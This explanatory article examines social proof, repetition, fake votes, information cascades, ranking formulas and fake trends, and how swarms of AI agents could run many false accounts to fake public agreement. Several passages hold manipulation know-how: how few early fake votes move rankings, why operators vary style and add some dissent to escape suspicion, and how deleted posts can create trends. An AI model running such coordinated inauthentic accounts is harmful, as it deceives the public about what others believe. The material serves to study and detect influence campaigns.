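# Social proof, repetition and coordination: forms of influence that need many accounts or a long presence, and what AI agents could do with them

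## How does influence across a network differ from persuading one person?

Social influence includes all the ways people change one another's beliefs, attitudes and behaviour. The most familiar is argument, in which a speaker gives reasons and a listener weighs them. Other kinds depend less on the reasons for a claim than on the context in which people encounter it. People notice how many others seem to agree, trust statements they have encountered before, and read what a website ranks highly or what the news is covering that week. Propagandists, advertisers and campaigners have long tried to shape that context, and online they have used paid staff and simple automated accounts to do it. Language models that can run accounts with little supervision may make this much cheaper.

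Suppose two people encounter the claim that their city's new water meters overcharge households. Marta hears it from a chatbot, which spends ten minutes setting out the case and answering her doubts. Paul instead scrolls past forty comments over a month from people who say their bills have doubled, sees the meters on a list of trending topics, and reads a story in the local paper about public anger. Most of the comments are a line long, and none would have convinced him by itself. By the end, he may believe that the meters are faulty, as Marta does. He probably also believes that most of his neighbours think so, and that the city ought to be talking about it.

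Paul may have much less evidence than he thinks. If one operator wrote all forty comments, the trending list counted those comments, and the journalist found the story on that list, then everything Paul saw goes back to one source. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, make this loss of independence central to their warning. A crowd's pooled judgement can beat an expert's, but only if its members judge separately. People who mistake coordinated voices for separate ones will give their agreement too much weight.

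Marta's case is **one-to-one persuasion**, an attempt by one speaker or message to change one person's mind, judged by comparing that person's answers before and after. Most experiments on AI persuasion are of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, researchers generally ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them a text or let them talk with a model, and then ask again. AI does well on such tests. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) links AI's advantage over professional persuaders to how much information it delivers in each conversation.

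Paul's case is an example of **network-scale influence**, which depends on many accounts, repeated exposure over time, or signals that a whole public shares. A chatbot that gives more facts in ten minutes may win more arguments, but the extra facts give Marta no reason to think her neighbours agree with her.

### A test for telling them apart

To tell the two apart, we can ask whether the effect would remain if the same words came only once, from one account. Marta would still have changed her mind, since that is more or less how she met the claim. Much of the effect on Paul would disappear, because just one of the forty comments, without the trending list or the news story, would give him little reason to think that anyone else was angry.

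Real campaigns mix ordinary persuasion with network influence. A few of the forty comments might contain a good argument that would work on Paul from any account. The test should therefore treat the effect of a single message as ordinary persuasion, and only the additional effect of the full campaign as the network's contribution. Going from forty comments to one removes both the crowd and the repetition, so finding out which of them mattered takes a further comparison, in which one account makes the same point many times.

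Weaver, Garcia and colleagues (2007), in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity*, compared reading an opinion from several people with reading it repeatedly from one person. They told 177 students that five New Jersey homeowners had met to discuss whether the state should preserve open space, an issue the researchers had invented. Some students read three favourable comments from three different homeowners. Others read the same three comments, all from one homeowner, and the rest read a single comment from that homeowner. Everyone then estimated what percentage of New Jersey homeowners supported the idea. The average estimates were 72% after three comments from three people, 66% after three comments from one person, and 57% after a single comment.

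By the test, estimates of public support fall by about 15 points when the opinion comes once from one person instead of from three people. In this study, Jim's repetition alone restores about nine of those points, or three-fifths of the difference. Weaver and colleagues report that, across their studies, one repetitive speaker had 90% of the influence of three speakers, but that figure appears to compare the whole estimates (66 is roughly nine-tenths of 72) and not the rise above a single comment. The pattern also held among the 137 students who correctly recalled how many people they had read, so it wasn't simply a result of students losing track of who was speaking.

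The students estimated other people's opinion and did not report whether they had come to favour open space themselves. The number of voices may matter less for beliefs about facts. O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...*, studied eyewitness memory and varied repetition and the number of sources separately. In their first experiment, 267 students watched a 20-minute television excerpt about a bank robbery and then read three interviews with supposed witnesses. False details appeared either once or three times, and the interviews came from either one witness or three. Repetition made the students more likely to accept the false details on a later memory test. The number of witnesses made no difference, either in this experiment or in a second one, where the researchers filmed the interviews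 with different actresses to make the change of speaker obvious.

These results may not extend to larger crowds or political opinions, since the experiment used three witnesses and asked about details such as the colour of a robber's cap. The source-number result also rests on few studies. The meta-analysis of it pooled eight comparisons, all from the researchers' own work and one earlier paper. Still, the two sets of experiments fit together reasonably well. Extra voices add something when people are judging how many others agree, but when people are judging what happened, repetition seems to account for most of the effect, even if it comes from a single voice.

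### Accounts, time and shared signals

Mechanisms of network-scale influence draw on three resources, in different proportions.

One difference is the number of apparently separate accounts. An observer responds to how many people seem to be speaking, whoever controls the accounts. The speakers may not need to pass as human. In a discussion experiment, *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that people moved further towards the view of a group of AI agents, and felt more pressure to conform, than when they faced fewer agents. An operator can also buy accounts. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026), by Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts of NATO's centre for strategic communications, tested how well platforms detect and counter fake engagement. The centre's summary, reproduced in Small Wars Journal, describes purchases on seven major platforms in 2025 and concludes that manipulation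 remains cheap and accessible.

The second difference is time, which lets a claim be repeated and lets people forget where they heard it. Weaver and colleagues showed the effect of forgetting in another experiment, with Princeton students who already knew that campus opinion was against founding professional schools. Reading one student argue for such schools three times instead of once did not raise their estimates of student support when they answered immediately. It did when they first spent five minutes on an unrelated news article (4.4 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale). They apparently still felt they had heard the opinion before, but had forgotten that it all came from one person. Resistance can also weaken over time. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI agents described an abstract shape to one another over 40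 rounds. The human players at first resisted wording from partners they took for AI, but increasingly accepted it as the agents' wording came close to the group's norm. That looks more like conformity than persuasion, because no one was arguing for anything.

The remaining resource is control of a shared signal, such as a star rating, a ranking, a trending list or a news agenda. Many people see the same signal, so whoever changes it affects all of them without addressing them directly. This control is valuable to an operator because getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Accounts can provide this control. In older coordinated campaigns, according to Schroeder and colleagues, accounts inflate how often content appears and how much engagement it gets, until the platform's algorithm shows it more widely.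 A newspaper editor or platform owner already has such control and doesn't need accounts to get it.

| Mechanism | Many separate accounts | Time | A shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake consensus: one operator creates an appearance of wide, independent agreement | Essential | Helpful | Helpful |
| Vote manipulation: controlled accounts change likes, votes, ratings or trend counts | Essential | Not needed | Essential |
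| Illusory-truth effect: a statement seems truer because one has met it before | Not needed | Essential | Helpful |
| Committed minority: some members of a group keep to one position whatever the others do | Depends on the size of the group | Essential | Not needed |
| Agenda setting: influence over which subjects people regard as important | Not needed by a powerful outlet | Usually needed | Essential |

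Only fake consensus and vote manipulation, of everything in this table, strictly require network scale, though writers on AI and influence sometimes treat the rest as if they did too. Faking consensus requires at least the appearance of many independent people. Platforms normally allow each account one vote, so an operator who wants to add five hundred votes has to control about five hundred accounts.

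Repetition requires reaching the same person on several occasions, which a single advertiser, politician or chatbot with a regular user can do. One powerful outlet can set an agenda by leading with the same subject every day for a month. A committed minority is an in-between case because its influence depends on its share of the group. One stubborn member makes up a fifth of a committee of five but a negligible part of a forum of ten thousand.

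Even a single speaker can create a false belief about what others think. A chatbot could tell Marta that most of her neighbours are angry about the meters, and if she trusts it, she ends up with the same belief about them as Paul. Jim's repeated comments also made a view look more popular than one comment did. But a single speaker cannot give Marta the experience of seeing her neighbours say it. Unlike Paul, she also knows she has heard from only one source, which is an obvious reason to doubt the claim. How much an operator gains from additional accounts depends on whether seeing a crowd is more powerful than being told about one, which is an empirical question.

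### False accounts, coordination and AI agents

A **false account** presents an identity that doesn't belong to whoever runs it. If software runs the account, researchers usually call it a social bot. People can also run false accounts, and those who use them together to deceive or disrupt are often called trolls. **Astroturfing** means faking grassroots support for a cause, a product or a person; the word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. It often involves false accounts, but a water company that secretly paid real customers to praise its meters under their own names would also be astroturfing.

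**Coordinated inauthentic behaviour** is when accounts act together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. The term requires both coordination and deception. A single false account can mislead people without coordinating with anyone, as *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) notes. Plenty of coordination is also honest, and *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) includes protests, boycotts and emergency communication among its examples.

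Facebook introduced the term in July 2018, when it announced further action against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that had used the platform to try to influence the 2016 US election. The company first defined it as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. By October 2019, according to Mannocci and colleagues, Facebook had narrowed the definition to operations in which fake accounts were central.

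The definition has changed over time. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy uses the term only for particularly sophisticated operations that rely on false identities and actively try to evade detection or look authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, and it separately banned networks that deliver fake engagement to mislead people about how popular something is. The current policy has dropped both passages, though other Meta rules may cover fake engagement. Reddit instead names vote manipulation explicitly, under the broader heading of content manipulation. Counts of the networks that platforms remove therefore depend partly on whose definition is used and from which year.

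A **large language model** is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to do tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. An **AI agent** is a language model connected to tools and memory to carry out a task over many steps, often with little human oversight. If the tools include a social media account, the agent can read a thread, reply in character, and return a week later with a record of what it said. In *IO Factory*, a system for simulating influence campaigns, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe older bots as cheap but repetitive and poor at conversation, and human operators as plausible but slow and expensive. Neither could easily pass for many different ordinary people over a long period, but an **AI swarm**, a set of agents with lasting identities and a shared aim, might be able to.

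Olejnik and colleagues argue that investigators cannot identify a campaign from isolated messages and have to look at behaviour across accounts and over time, and at how people came to see the content. Each of the forty comments about Paul's water meters could pass for an ordinary complaint. Any evidence that one operator wrote them all would be in how the accounts behave together.

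## Why does apparent agreement among many people change minds?

Paul could move towards what his neighbours seem to think for two different reasons. He might reason that forty households are unlikely to have misread their bills, so something is probably wrong with the meters. Or he might have no opinion about the meters but not want to be the only person on the street who defends the water company.

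*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) named two kinds of influence. **Informational influence** leads someone to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. **Normative influence** leads someone to conform to what another person expects, to gain approval and avoid alienation. **Social proof** is informational influence from a crowd, in which someone takes what other people seem to believe or do as evidence of what is true or right. A count of likes can produce it, and so can a row of comments.

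Informational and normative influence usually occur together, but either can occur alone. People say things they don't believe to keep the peace, and they sometimes believe an opponent they have no wish to please. The effect of a fake consensus depends on which kind of influence is at work. If Paul only wants to fit in, forty comments may keep him quiet at a public meeting without changing his opinion of the meters. If he takes the comments as evidence, he will probably still believe the meters are faulty after he closes the website.

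### One person against a unanimous group

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the classic experiments. Asch seated seven to nine male students in a classroom and had them call out, in turn, which of three lines matched the length of a fourth. People who do this task alone get it wrong less than 1% of the time. But all except one of the students were Asch's helpers, and in 12 of the 18 rounds the helpers gave the same wrong answer. Asch tested 123 students this way, and 36.8% of their answers in those rounds followed the group.

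The students' spoken answers did not reliably show what they believed. When Asch interviewed them afterwards, some of those who had given in said they had quickly decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others had suspected that everyone was just following the first speaker, but gave in anyway. Some of the students who kept to the right answer had come to think the group was correct, but felt obliged to report what they saw. About a quarter of the students never gave in, and a few gave in nearly every time.

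Asch also varied the number of opponents. Against one, students made errors 3.6% of the time, against two 13.6%, and against three 31.8%. After that, extra opponents added very little. The error rate was 35.1% against four, 37.1% against seven and 31.2% against fifteen. In a small conversation, then, an operator may get most of the available pressure from three or four accounts. (How large a share of a whole community an operator would need is a separate question, because Asch's groups only ever had one person to move.)

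The group's unanimity mattered far more than its size. When Asch gave the student a partner who answered correctly, errors fell to a quarter of their usual level. Errors still dropped to 9% when the partner always chose a line that was further from the truth than the group's choice. When the partner switched to the majority after six rounds, students then gave in about as often as if they had never had a partner. When the partner instead left for an appointment with the dean, some of the partner's effect remained.

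Asch's main result has held up reasonably well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications in which the average error rate was 25%.

Franzen and Mader then asked the same students five political questions, again after most of the others in the group had answered aloud, all in agreement. When the group said that trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students agreed. When the group said they shouldn't, 29% of the students said they should. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points. This gap compares students pushed in opposite directions, so the average shift from what they would have said alone must be smaller. The questions were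 also mild, and many students may never have thought about them. The researchers did not ask the students again in private.

To find out how much of this is a wish to fit in, Deutsch and Gerard changed who could see whom. In their version of the line task, 101 students at New York University faced three people who gave wrong answers in 24 rounds. Some students sat in the same room as these people. Others sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights on a panel seemed to show what three other students had chosen. An accomplice controlled the lights, so this was an early laboratory case of fake consensus in which one person played three.

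Among students who did not write down an answer first, those in the room made 7.1 errors on average, and those behind partitions made 5.9. Removing face-to-face contact therefore removed only about a sixth of the effect. Some of the students behind partitions hadn't realised their answers were anonymous, so the 5.9 probably includes some normative influence. The result still shows that a row of lights can sway people, and a row of comments is fairly similar.

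Two other changes had much larger effects. In one, the researchers told students behind partitions that they formed a team and the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.5, even though each error hurt the team's chances, and seven of the fifteen students mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. In the other, students wrote their own answer on paper before seeing anyone else's. Among students behind partitions, errors fell to 1.4. A fake crowd may therefore influence people most when it seems to consist of people like them and when they see it before taking a position.

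### When agreement is good evidence

Following a crowd can be perfectly sensible. Suppose Paul begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that the meters are faulty, which is odds of 1 to 4. He then reads ten complaints, and each is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the meters are faulty as if they are fine. This figure is the **likelihood ratio** of a complaint, and 1.5 is weak evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, says to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio once for each independent piece of evidence:

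new odds = old odds × 1.5ⁿ, where n is the number of independent sources

If ten residents wrote the complaints separately, the multiplier is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Paul's odds go from 1:4 to about 14:1, so his belief should rise to about 93%. If one operator wrote all ten, the other nine complaints add no evidence to the first. Paul should multiply by 1.5 only once, and his belief should rise to about 27%.

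| Independent sources behind the ten complaints | Odds that the meters are faulty | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 to 1 | 27.3% |
| 2 | 0.56 to 1 | 36.0% |
| 3 | 0.84 to 1 | 45.8% |
| 5 | 1.90 to 1 | 65.5% |
| 10 | 14.4 to 1 | 93.5% |

Even 27% would be justified only if the operator were as reliable as an honest resident. An operator who would have posted the complaints whether or not the meters worked has given Paul no evidence about the meters, so he should stay at 20%.

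Paul doesn't know how many people wrote the comments, and even a slight suspicion that one operator wrote them all should make a large difference to his conclusion. Suppose that residents who comment on the meters complain 60% of the time if the meters are faulty and 40% of the time if they are fine, which again gives a ratio of 1.5. Ten independent residents would then all complain less than 1% of the time, even if the meters were faulty. A single operator can produce ten matching complaints as easily as one, so perfect agreement is itself a sign of coordination. If Paul had started with just a 1% chance that one operator (as reliable as one resident) was behind all the comments, ten out of ten complaints should raise his estimate of the chance that the meters are faulty to only about 42%.

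A clever operator would therefore include some disagreement. Asch similarly had his confederates answer correctly in six of the eighteen rounds to make the students less likely to suspect a plot, and only a few students suspected one.

### Do people check whether sources are independent?

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) tested whether people make this kind of correction in *The Illusion of Consensus*. In their first experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles that predicted growth, each citing a different expert, and one article that predicted the opposite. A second group read the same five articles, except that the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read only one article on each side. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

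Compared with readers of a single optimistic article, readers of four articles were 15 points more confident when the articles cited four different experts and 13 points more confident when they all cited the same one. The two-point difference was not statistically significant, so people gave one repeated expert nearly as much weight as four. Most readers could pick out which experts the articles had cited, and the result held among those who identified every expert correctly, so missing the repetition doesn't explain it.

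Treating one source as the equal of four might not be a mistake. If four journalists all turn to the same economist, perhaps she is the best one. Yousif and colleagues therefore replaced the journalists with students writing essays about a Swedish tax proposal, and each supporting essay contained the same six facts. In this version, the difference between one source and four was a single point. Readers could still have assumed that the students had picked the most convincing source, as the researchers acknowledge, but this seems a weak reason for treating one source like four.

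In another experiment, researchers first asked people whether they would find articles more believable if each cited a different source or all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred the shared source. Yet the half who chose separate sources showed much the same pattern when they read the articles. Four sources raised their confidence by 20 points and one repeated source by 14. The researchers report that this difference was not significant, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real six-point discount. Asking people to recall the sources before giving their opinion may also have led them to partly discount the repeated source, though this effect appeared only after the researchers excluded the most extreme answers.

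People did much better when the claim was about something a witness could see. In the last experiment, articles reported a bear at a local high school. Four articles with four witnesses raised confidence by 23 points over a single article, while four articles that relied on one witness raised it by only 4. Readers evidently understood that repeating one student's story adds little evidence. They seem to have more trouble with questions like economic forecasts, where it is less clear what another source could add.

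These readers could see that the articles shared a source, but Paul can't see that the accounts do, because their operator hides it. The bear experiment also suggests how an operator could get around people's tendency to discount repeated reports from one source. Paul would probably discount forty accounts that all passed on one neighbour's story, but if each account complains about its own bill, he appears to have forty separate witnesses, and counting them carefully will mislead him further.

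### Crowds of AI agents

Participants in these older experiments thought they were hearing from other people. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* replaced the human group with AI agents. Its 94 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. Everyone heard the same arguments in the same order, and only the number of agents presenting them changed. This separates the effect of group size from the effect of the amount of argument.

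When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. The difference of about 0.7 standard deviations is sizeable, but each group had only about thirty people. Three agents had an advantage over one when the topic was video games, but not when it was cars. Five agents did not shift opinion significantly more than one. The researchers suggest that people resisted five unanimous opponents because they felt their freedom to choose was under threat, though the study didn't measure this directly.

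The participants' own accounts suggest normative influence. One person in the single-agent group (3%) reported feeling pressure to agree, compared with four (12%) in the three-agent group and six (20%) in the five-agent group. One participant compared the agents to a high-school clique. A separate host agent pointed out when the others all agreed, which probably added to the pressure. By contrast, ratings of informational influence were no higher with more agents. But the questions were fairly blunt, such as whether the agents' opinion had influenced the participant's decision, so they may have missed some informational influence.

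The researchers had told participants that they were talking to AI, which may explain the result. If people assume that five agents run on the same system, they are right to treat the fifth agent's agreement as repetition rather than new evidence. They would not have that reason to discount it if an operator's accounts passed for human, so the experiment could understate the informational influence of a hidden AI crowd. It could also overstate the normative influence, since few people scrolling past strangers' comments have a host telling them that they are the only one who disagrees.

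*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared questions of fact with questions of value. In the experiment, 127 people in Britain and the United States discussed one of each with three agents built on GPT-4o. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one opposed and two supported the participant. The gradual-conversion condition started the same way, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth. Participants rated their opinion and their confidence at the start and after each of the four rounds.

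On factual questions, people changed their opinions most when all three agents opposed them from the start. They changed more than people who watched the agents convert one by one, by 0.68 to 1.06 in Hedges' g, which measures the gap between groups in standard deviations (0.8 is conventionally large). They also gained confidence faster than people who faced a lone dissenter, by 0.67 to 0.80 in the middle rounds. By the end, people who had watched the agents convert one by one were also more confident than those who faced a lone dissenter, by 0.77. Lee and Lee think growing agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. On value questions, the differences were smaller and less consistent.

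These effects are less impressive than they look, because the large differences in opinion are in absolute change, which counts movement away from the agents as well as towards them. When the researchers accounted for direction, the effect of the majority condition narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.052). Of the 41 people who faced a unanimous majority on a factual question, 10 moved steadily towards the agents, 7 became firmer in their original view, and 24 went back and forth. Three opposing agents also probably made more opposing arguments than one did, so the size of the majority may not explain the whole effect.

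This is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. Lee and Lee found the clearest effects on questions of fact, where informational influence would be expected to matter most, but participants in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* reported pressure and no extra informational influence. The students in Bern shifted a great deal on political questions, possibly because they had to answer aloud in front of people, while Lee and Lee's participants moved a slider in an online chat. People with little reason to seek the approval of three chatbots may still treat the chatbots' answers as evidence. No experiment here varied both the audience and the type of question in the same experiment, so this explanation remains a guess.

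People also resisted when the agreement looked arranged. Lee and Lee's participants often inferred coordinated pressure when the agents sounded repetitive, unresponsive or scripted, and some became firmer in their original view as a result. Agents that changed sides without explanation raised similar suspicions. In the minority condition, some participants dismissed the two agents that supported them as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the one that didn't. So people sometimes consider whether speakers are independent, but they seem to judge this by style. An operator with a good enough language model can vary the style of its accounts without making them any more independent.

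Dissent is harder for an operator to manage. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had an AI agent urge 480 people in Japan to eat more healthily. Some talked to it alone, while for others a second AI agent joined the conversation as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts. In some versions the second agent gave in at the third exchange, and participants' own acceptance jumped at the same moment. (They rated it afterwards, having practised judging whether the agent had accepted the argument, so some may have guessed what the study was about.)

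Yet people whose companion gave in did not change their attitudes significantly more than people who had no companion. A companion who held out had a clearer effect, reducing attitude change by 0.36 points on a five-point scale compared with the persuader working alone. An operator can make sure that its own accounts never disagree with each other, but it usually can't stop other people from replying. One resident who posts a photograph of an ordinary water bill might help Paul resist the apparent consensus, as a single partner helped Asch's students resist the majority.

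## How do fake votes and likes change what people see and value?

Suppose one of Paul's neighbours complains about the water meters on a local forum, and the operator's accounts give the complaint twenty likes. Paul may notice the number and take the complaint more seriously, which is social proof without any words. Or the forum's software may count the likes and move the complaint to the top of the page, so Paul reads a post he would otherwise have missed. The likes then affect him even if he never looks at the number.

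These two effects multiply. Suppose 1,000 people would have read the complaint anyway, and 5% of readers vote it up and 1% vote it down, for a net score of 40. If the fake likes persuade slightly more readers, so that 6% vote it up, the score from real readers rises to 50. If the likes instead double the number of readers without changing anyone's opinion, it rises to 80. If they do both, it rises to 100. A rising score is poor evidence that anyone has changed their mind, because on a site where most votes are positive, almost anything scores higher when more people see it.

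### How two votes can start a cascade

Copying other people's choices can be sensible for each person and still lead the whole group to a wrong choice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained this through **information cascades** in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when someone's best option, after seeing what earlier people chose, is to copy them, whatever their own information suggests.

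Suppose residents come to the complaint one at a time, and each votes it up if they think the meters are probably faulty and down if not. At the start, they consider faulty and working meters equally likely. Each has looked at their own bill, which points to the right answer 60% of the time, and can see all the earlier votes. When the evidence is tied, they go with their own bill.

The first resident votes as their bill suggests, so everyone can work out what that bill looked like. The second does too, because even if their bill disagrees with the first vote, the evidence is tied and they go with their own bill. Suppose both vote up. The third resident has a normal bill, but that is one bill against two, so they vote up as well. The fourth knows that the third would have voted up regardless, so they learn nothing from that vote and are in the same position as the third. The same is true of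 everyone who comes later, so the complaint could collect 1,000 up-votes that reflect the evidence of only two bills.

If the first two residents disagree, their votes cancel out and the process starts again with the third. Even when the meters work perfectly, there is a 31% chance that residents eventually fall into a cascade of up-votes. If an operator adds one fake up-vote at the start and residents take it for a real one, the chance rises to 58%. Two fake up-votes make the cascade certain, because the first real resident then sees two up-votes and follows them, as the third resident did.

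Real voters don't behave as strictly as those in the model. They can abstain, and many trust their own bill more than a stranger's vote. The model also implies that cascades break easily. If someone published a test of the meters that was only as reliable as one resident's bill, the next person with a normal bill would vote down again. That assumes residents realise how little evidence the 1,000 votes contain. The experiments on shared sources suggest that many people would treat the votes as closer to 1,000 separate judgements, and those people would be harder to persuade.

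### Songs and comments

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so that they could watch the songs' popularity develop eight separate times. The same design could help to measure the influence of AI accounts.

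In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among visitors who saw no counts. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no counts. The best songs by this measure rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

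In the first version of the experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each visitor, so a high download count couldn't give a song a better place. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. Success was more unequal and harder to predict in the second version. This suggests that ranking songs adds to the effect of showing the counts, although a sorted column also makes the counts harder to ignore. Even in the grid, a high count may have encouraged visitors to try a song without making them like it any better.

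The early leads in these markets came from the real choices of the first few visitors. *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) describes a later experiment with 12,207 people, in which visitors were shown false counts that reversed the true order of popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested a much smaller intervention, a single fake vote, on a working news site where readers could vote on one another's comments. Their experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. According to a press report reposted by Observatório da Imprensa, they gave 4,049 comments an up-vote and 1,942 a down-vote immediately after posting, and left the others alone. The first reader of a comment with a fake up-vote was 32% more likely to vote it up than the first reader of an untouched comment. Readers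 were no more likely to vote it down, so they did not correct the false vote. Comments given a fake up-vote ended up with scores 25% higher on average.

The site sorted comments by recency, so the extra vote could not have moved a comment up the page. It could still have drawn more attention or attracted a different sort of voter. To check, the researchers followed the same users over time. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the fake votes inspired more voting, but there was little sign that they attracted mainly people who vote positively. The proportion of up-votes also changed within groups of users, and Taylor concludes that changes of opinion were at least a significant part of the effect.

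Fake down-votes, by contrast, made some readers more likely to vote a comment down but others more likely to vote it up, and the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind the music market, told MIT News that this would be easier to explain if the site's users were generally positive, and asked whether other sites would show the same pattern. Fake up-votes had a detectable effect on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun".

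### What a vote does to a ranking

On Reddit, where users submit posts to forums called subreddits and vote on them, votes also decide the order in which posts appear. Reddit used to publish the code for its "hot" ranking, and Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, takes it apart. For a post with more up-votes than down-votes:

hot score = log₁₀(up-votes − down-votes) + posting time ÷ 45,000

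The posting time is counted in seconds from a fixed date, so newer posts start with higher scores. Posting 45,000 seconds (12.5 hours) later adds one point. The logarithm turns 1 net vote into 0 points, 10 into 1 point and 100 into 2, so a post with 1 net vote needs 9 more for its first point from votes and another 90 for its second.

Fake votes are therefore worth far more to a post that has few real ones. Here is what five of them do at different stages:

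| Net votes before | Net votes after | Equivalent to posting later by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 hours 44 minutes |
| 10 | 15 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 100 | 105 | 16 minutes |
| 1,000 | 1,005 | 1.6 minutes |

Miller points out that the formula ignores the share of votes that are positive. A post with 1,100 up-votes and 1,000 down-votes gets the same credit as one with 100 up-votes and no down-votes. That helps an operator whose post many readers dislike, as long as slightly more like it.

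Down-votes could do even more damage under an older version of Reddit's code, reproduced on Coderwall, a site for programmers. That version gave a post no credit for its posting time if its up-votes and down-votes were equal, and subtracted the credit if down-votes were ahead. For a post made at the start of 2014, the credit was worth more than 5,600 points, while 1,000 net votes were worth 3. A single down-vote that took a new post from one net vote to zero would therefore have put it below every post with a positive score. Reddit has since stopped publishing its code, so these numbers describe an earlier version of the site.

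Glenski and Weninger (2016) tested the effect of single votes on Reddit in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program picked 93,019 new posts and randomly gave each an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. Four days later, they recorded the scores and subtracted their own votes. Posts with a fake up-vote scored 11% higher on average than untouched posts, and posts with a fake down-vote scored 5% lower. The fake up-vote also made a post 25% more likely to reach a score of 2,000, which very few posts do.

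Glenski and Weninger attribute the increase mainly to visibility. An up-vote moves a post higher, more people see it, and most people who vote on Reddit vote up. This explanation fits the formula, but they inferred it from how the site works and did not count readers, so some of the effect may have come from people who liked the post more because they saw its higher score. Oddly, a vote had less effect on Reddit, where it could change both a post's visibility and people's opinion of it, than on the news site, where it couldn't affect the order. The two sites differ in too many ways to say why.

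The results for down-votes conflict more directly. Readers of the news site offset a fake down-vote, but Reddit's readers did not. When Glenski and Weninger repeated the experiment with Reddit comments, one down-vote cut the final score by 37% on average, while an up-vote had no reliable effect. The most likely explanation is that people can only offset a down-vote on a comment they see. Down-voted comments kept their position on the news site, but on Reddit they moved down the page, and in a long discussion they could drop out of the 200 comments that the site showed by default.

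Glenski and Weninger had also expected immediate votes to matter most, and had delayed some of theirs by up to an hour. The delay weakened the effect on comments but made little difference for posts. The result for posts makes sense because at least half of them finished with a score of 2 or less, so a vote that arrived after an hour was often still one of the first. The formula gives a vote more weight when there are few others, however late it comes.

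### Bought votes and fake trends

One random vote is a very mild form of manipulation. SiliconANGLE (2016) describes two journalists, Harper and McGregor, who spent just under $200 on fake Reddit accounts, invented a news story, posted it to the United Kingdom subreddit and voted it up. The story soon reached the subreddit's front page. Weninger told them that three to five votes were enough for a sizeable impact.

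The size of the forum makes a difference. Vice reports that researchers funded by Radio Free Asia created fake accounts and easily got posts to the front page of a subreddit about network security. They had less success on the much busier r/worldnews, though they pushed one post's score down from 70 to 30. *Manipulating Visibility of Political and Apolitical Threads on Reddit via Score Boosting* (Carman, Koerber and colleagues, 2018) examines the same tactic in political and non-political discussions. In all these tests, researchers or journalists did the manipulating, so the results show what is possible but not how often it happens.

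*Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2021) studied Twitter's list of trending topics in Turkey and found that groups of accounts would post a chosen phrase at almost the same moment, then delete the posts within minutes. Twitter's algorithm still counted the deleted posts. In 71% of the cases that the researchers timed, the accounts had deleted all of their posts before the phrase reached the list, so anyone who clicked on the trend could not see the posts that had created it.

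The researchers identified more than 19,000 phrases that trended with the help of fake posts between June 2015 and September 2019, and about 108,000 accounts that took part. During the summer of 2019, fake trends made up 47% of the top five trends in Turkey on an average day and about 20% of the top ten worldwide. In at least nine cases out of ten, the fake posts created the trend rather than boosting a discussion already under way.

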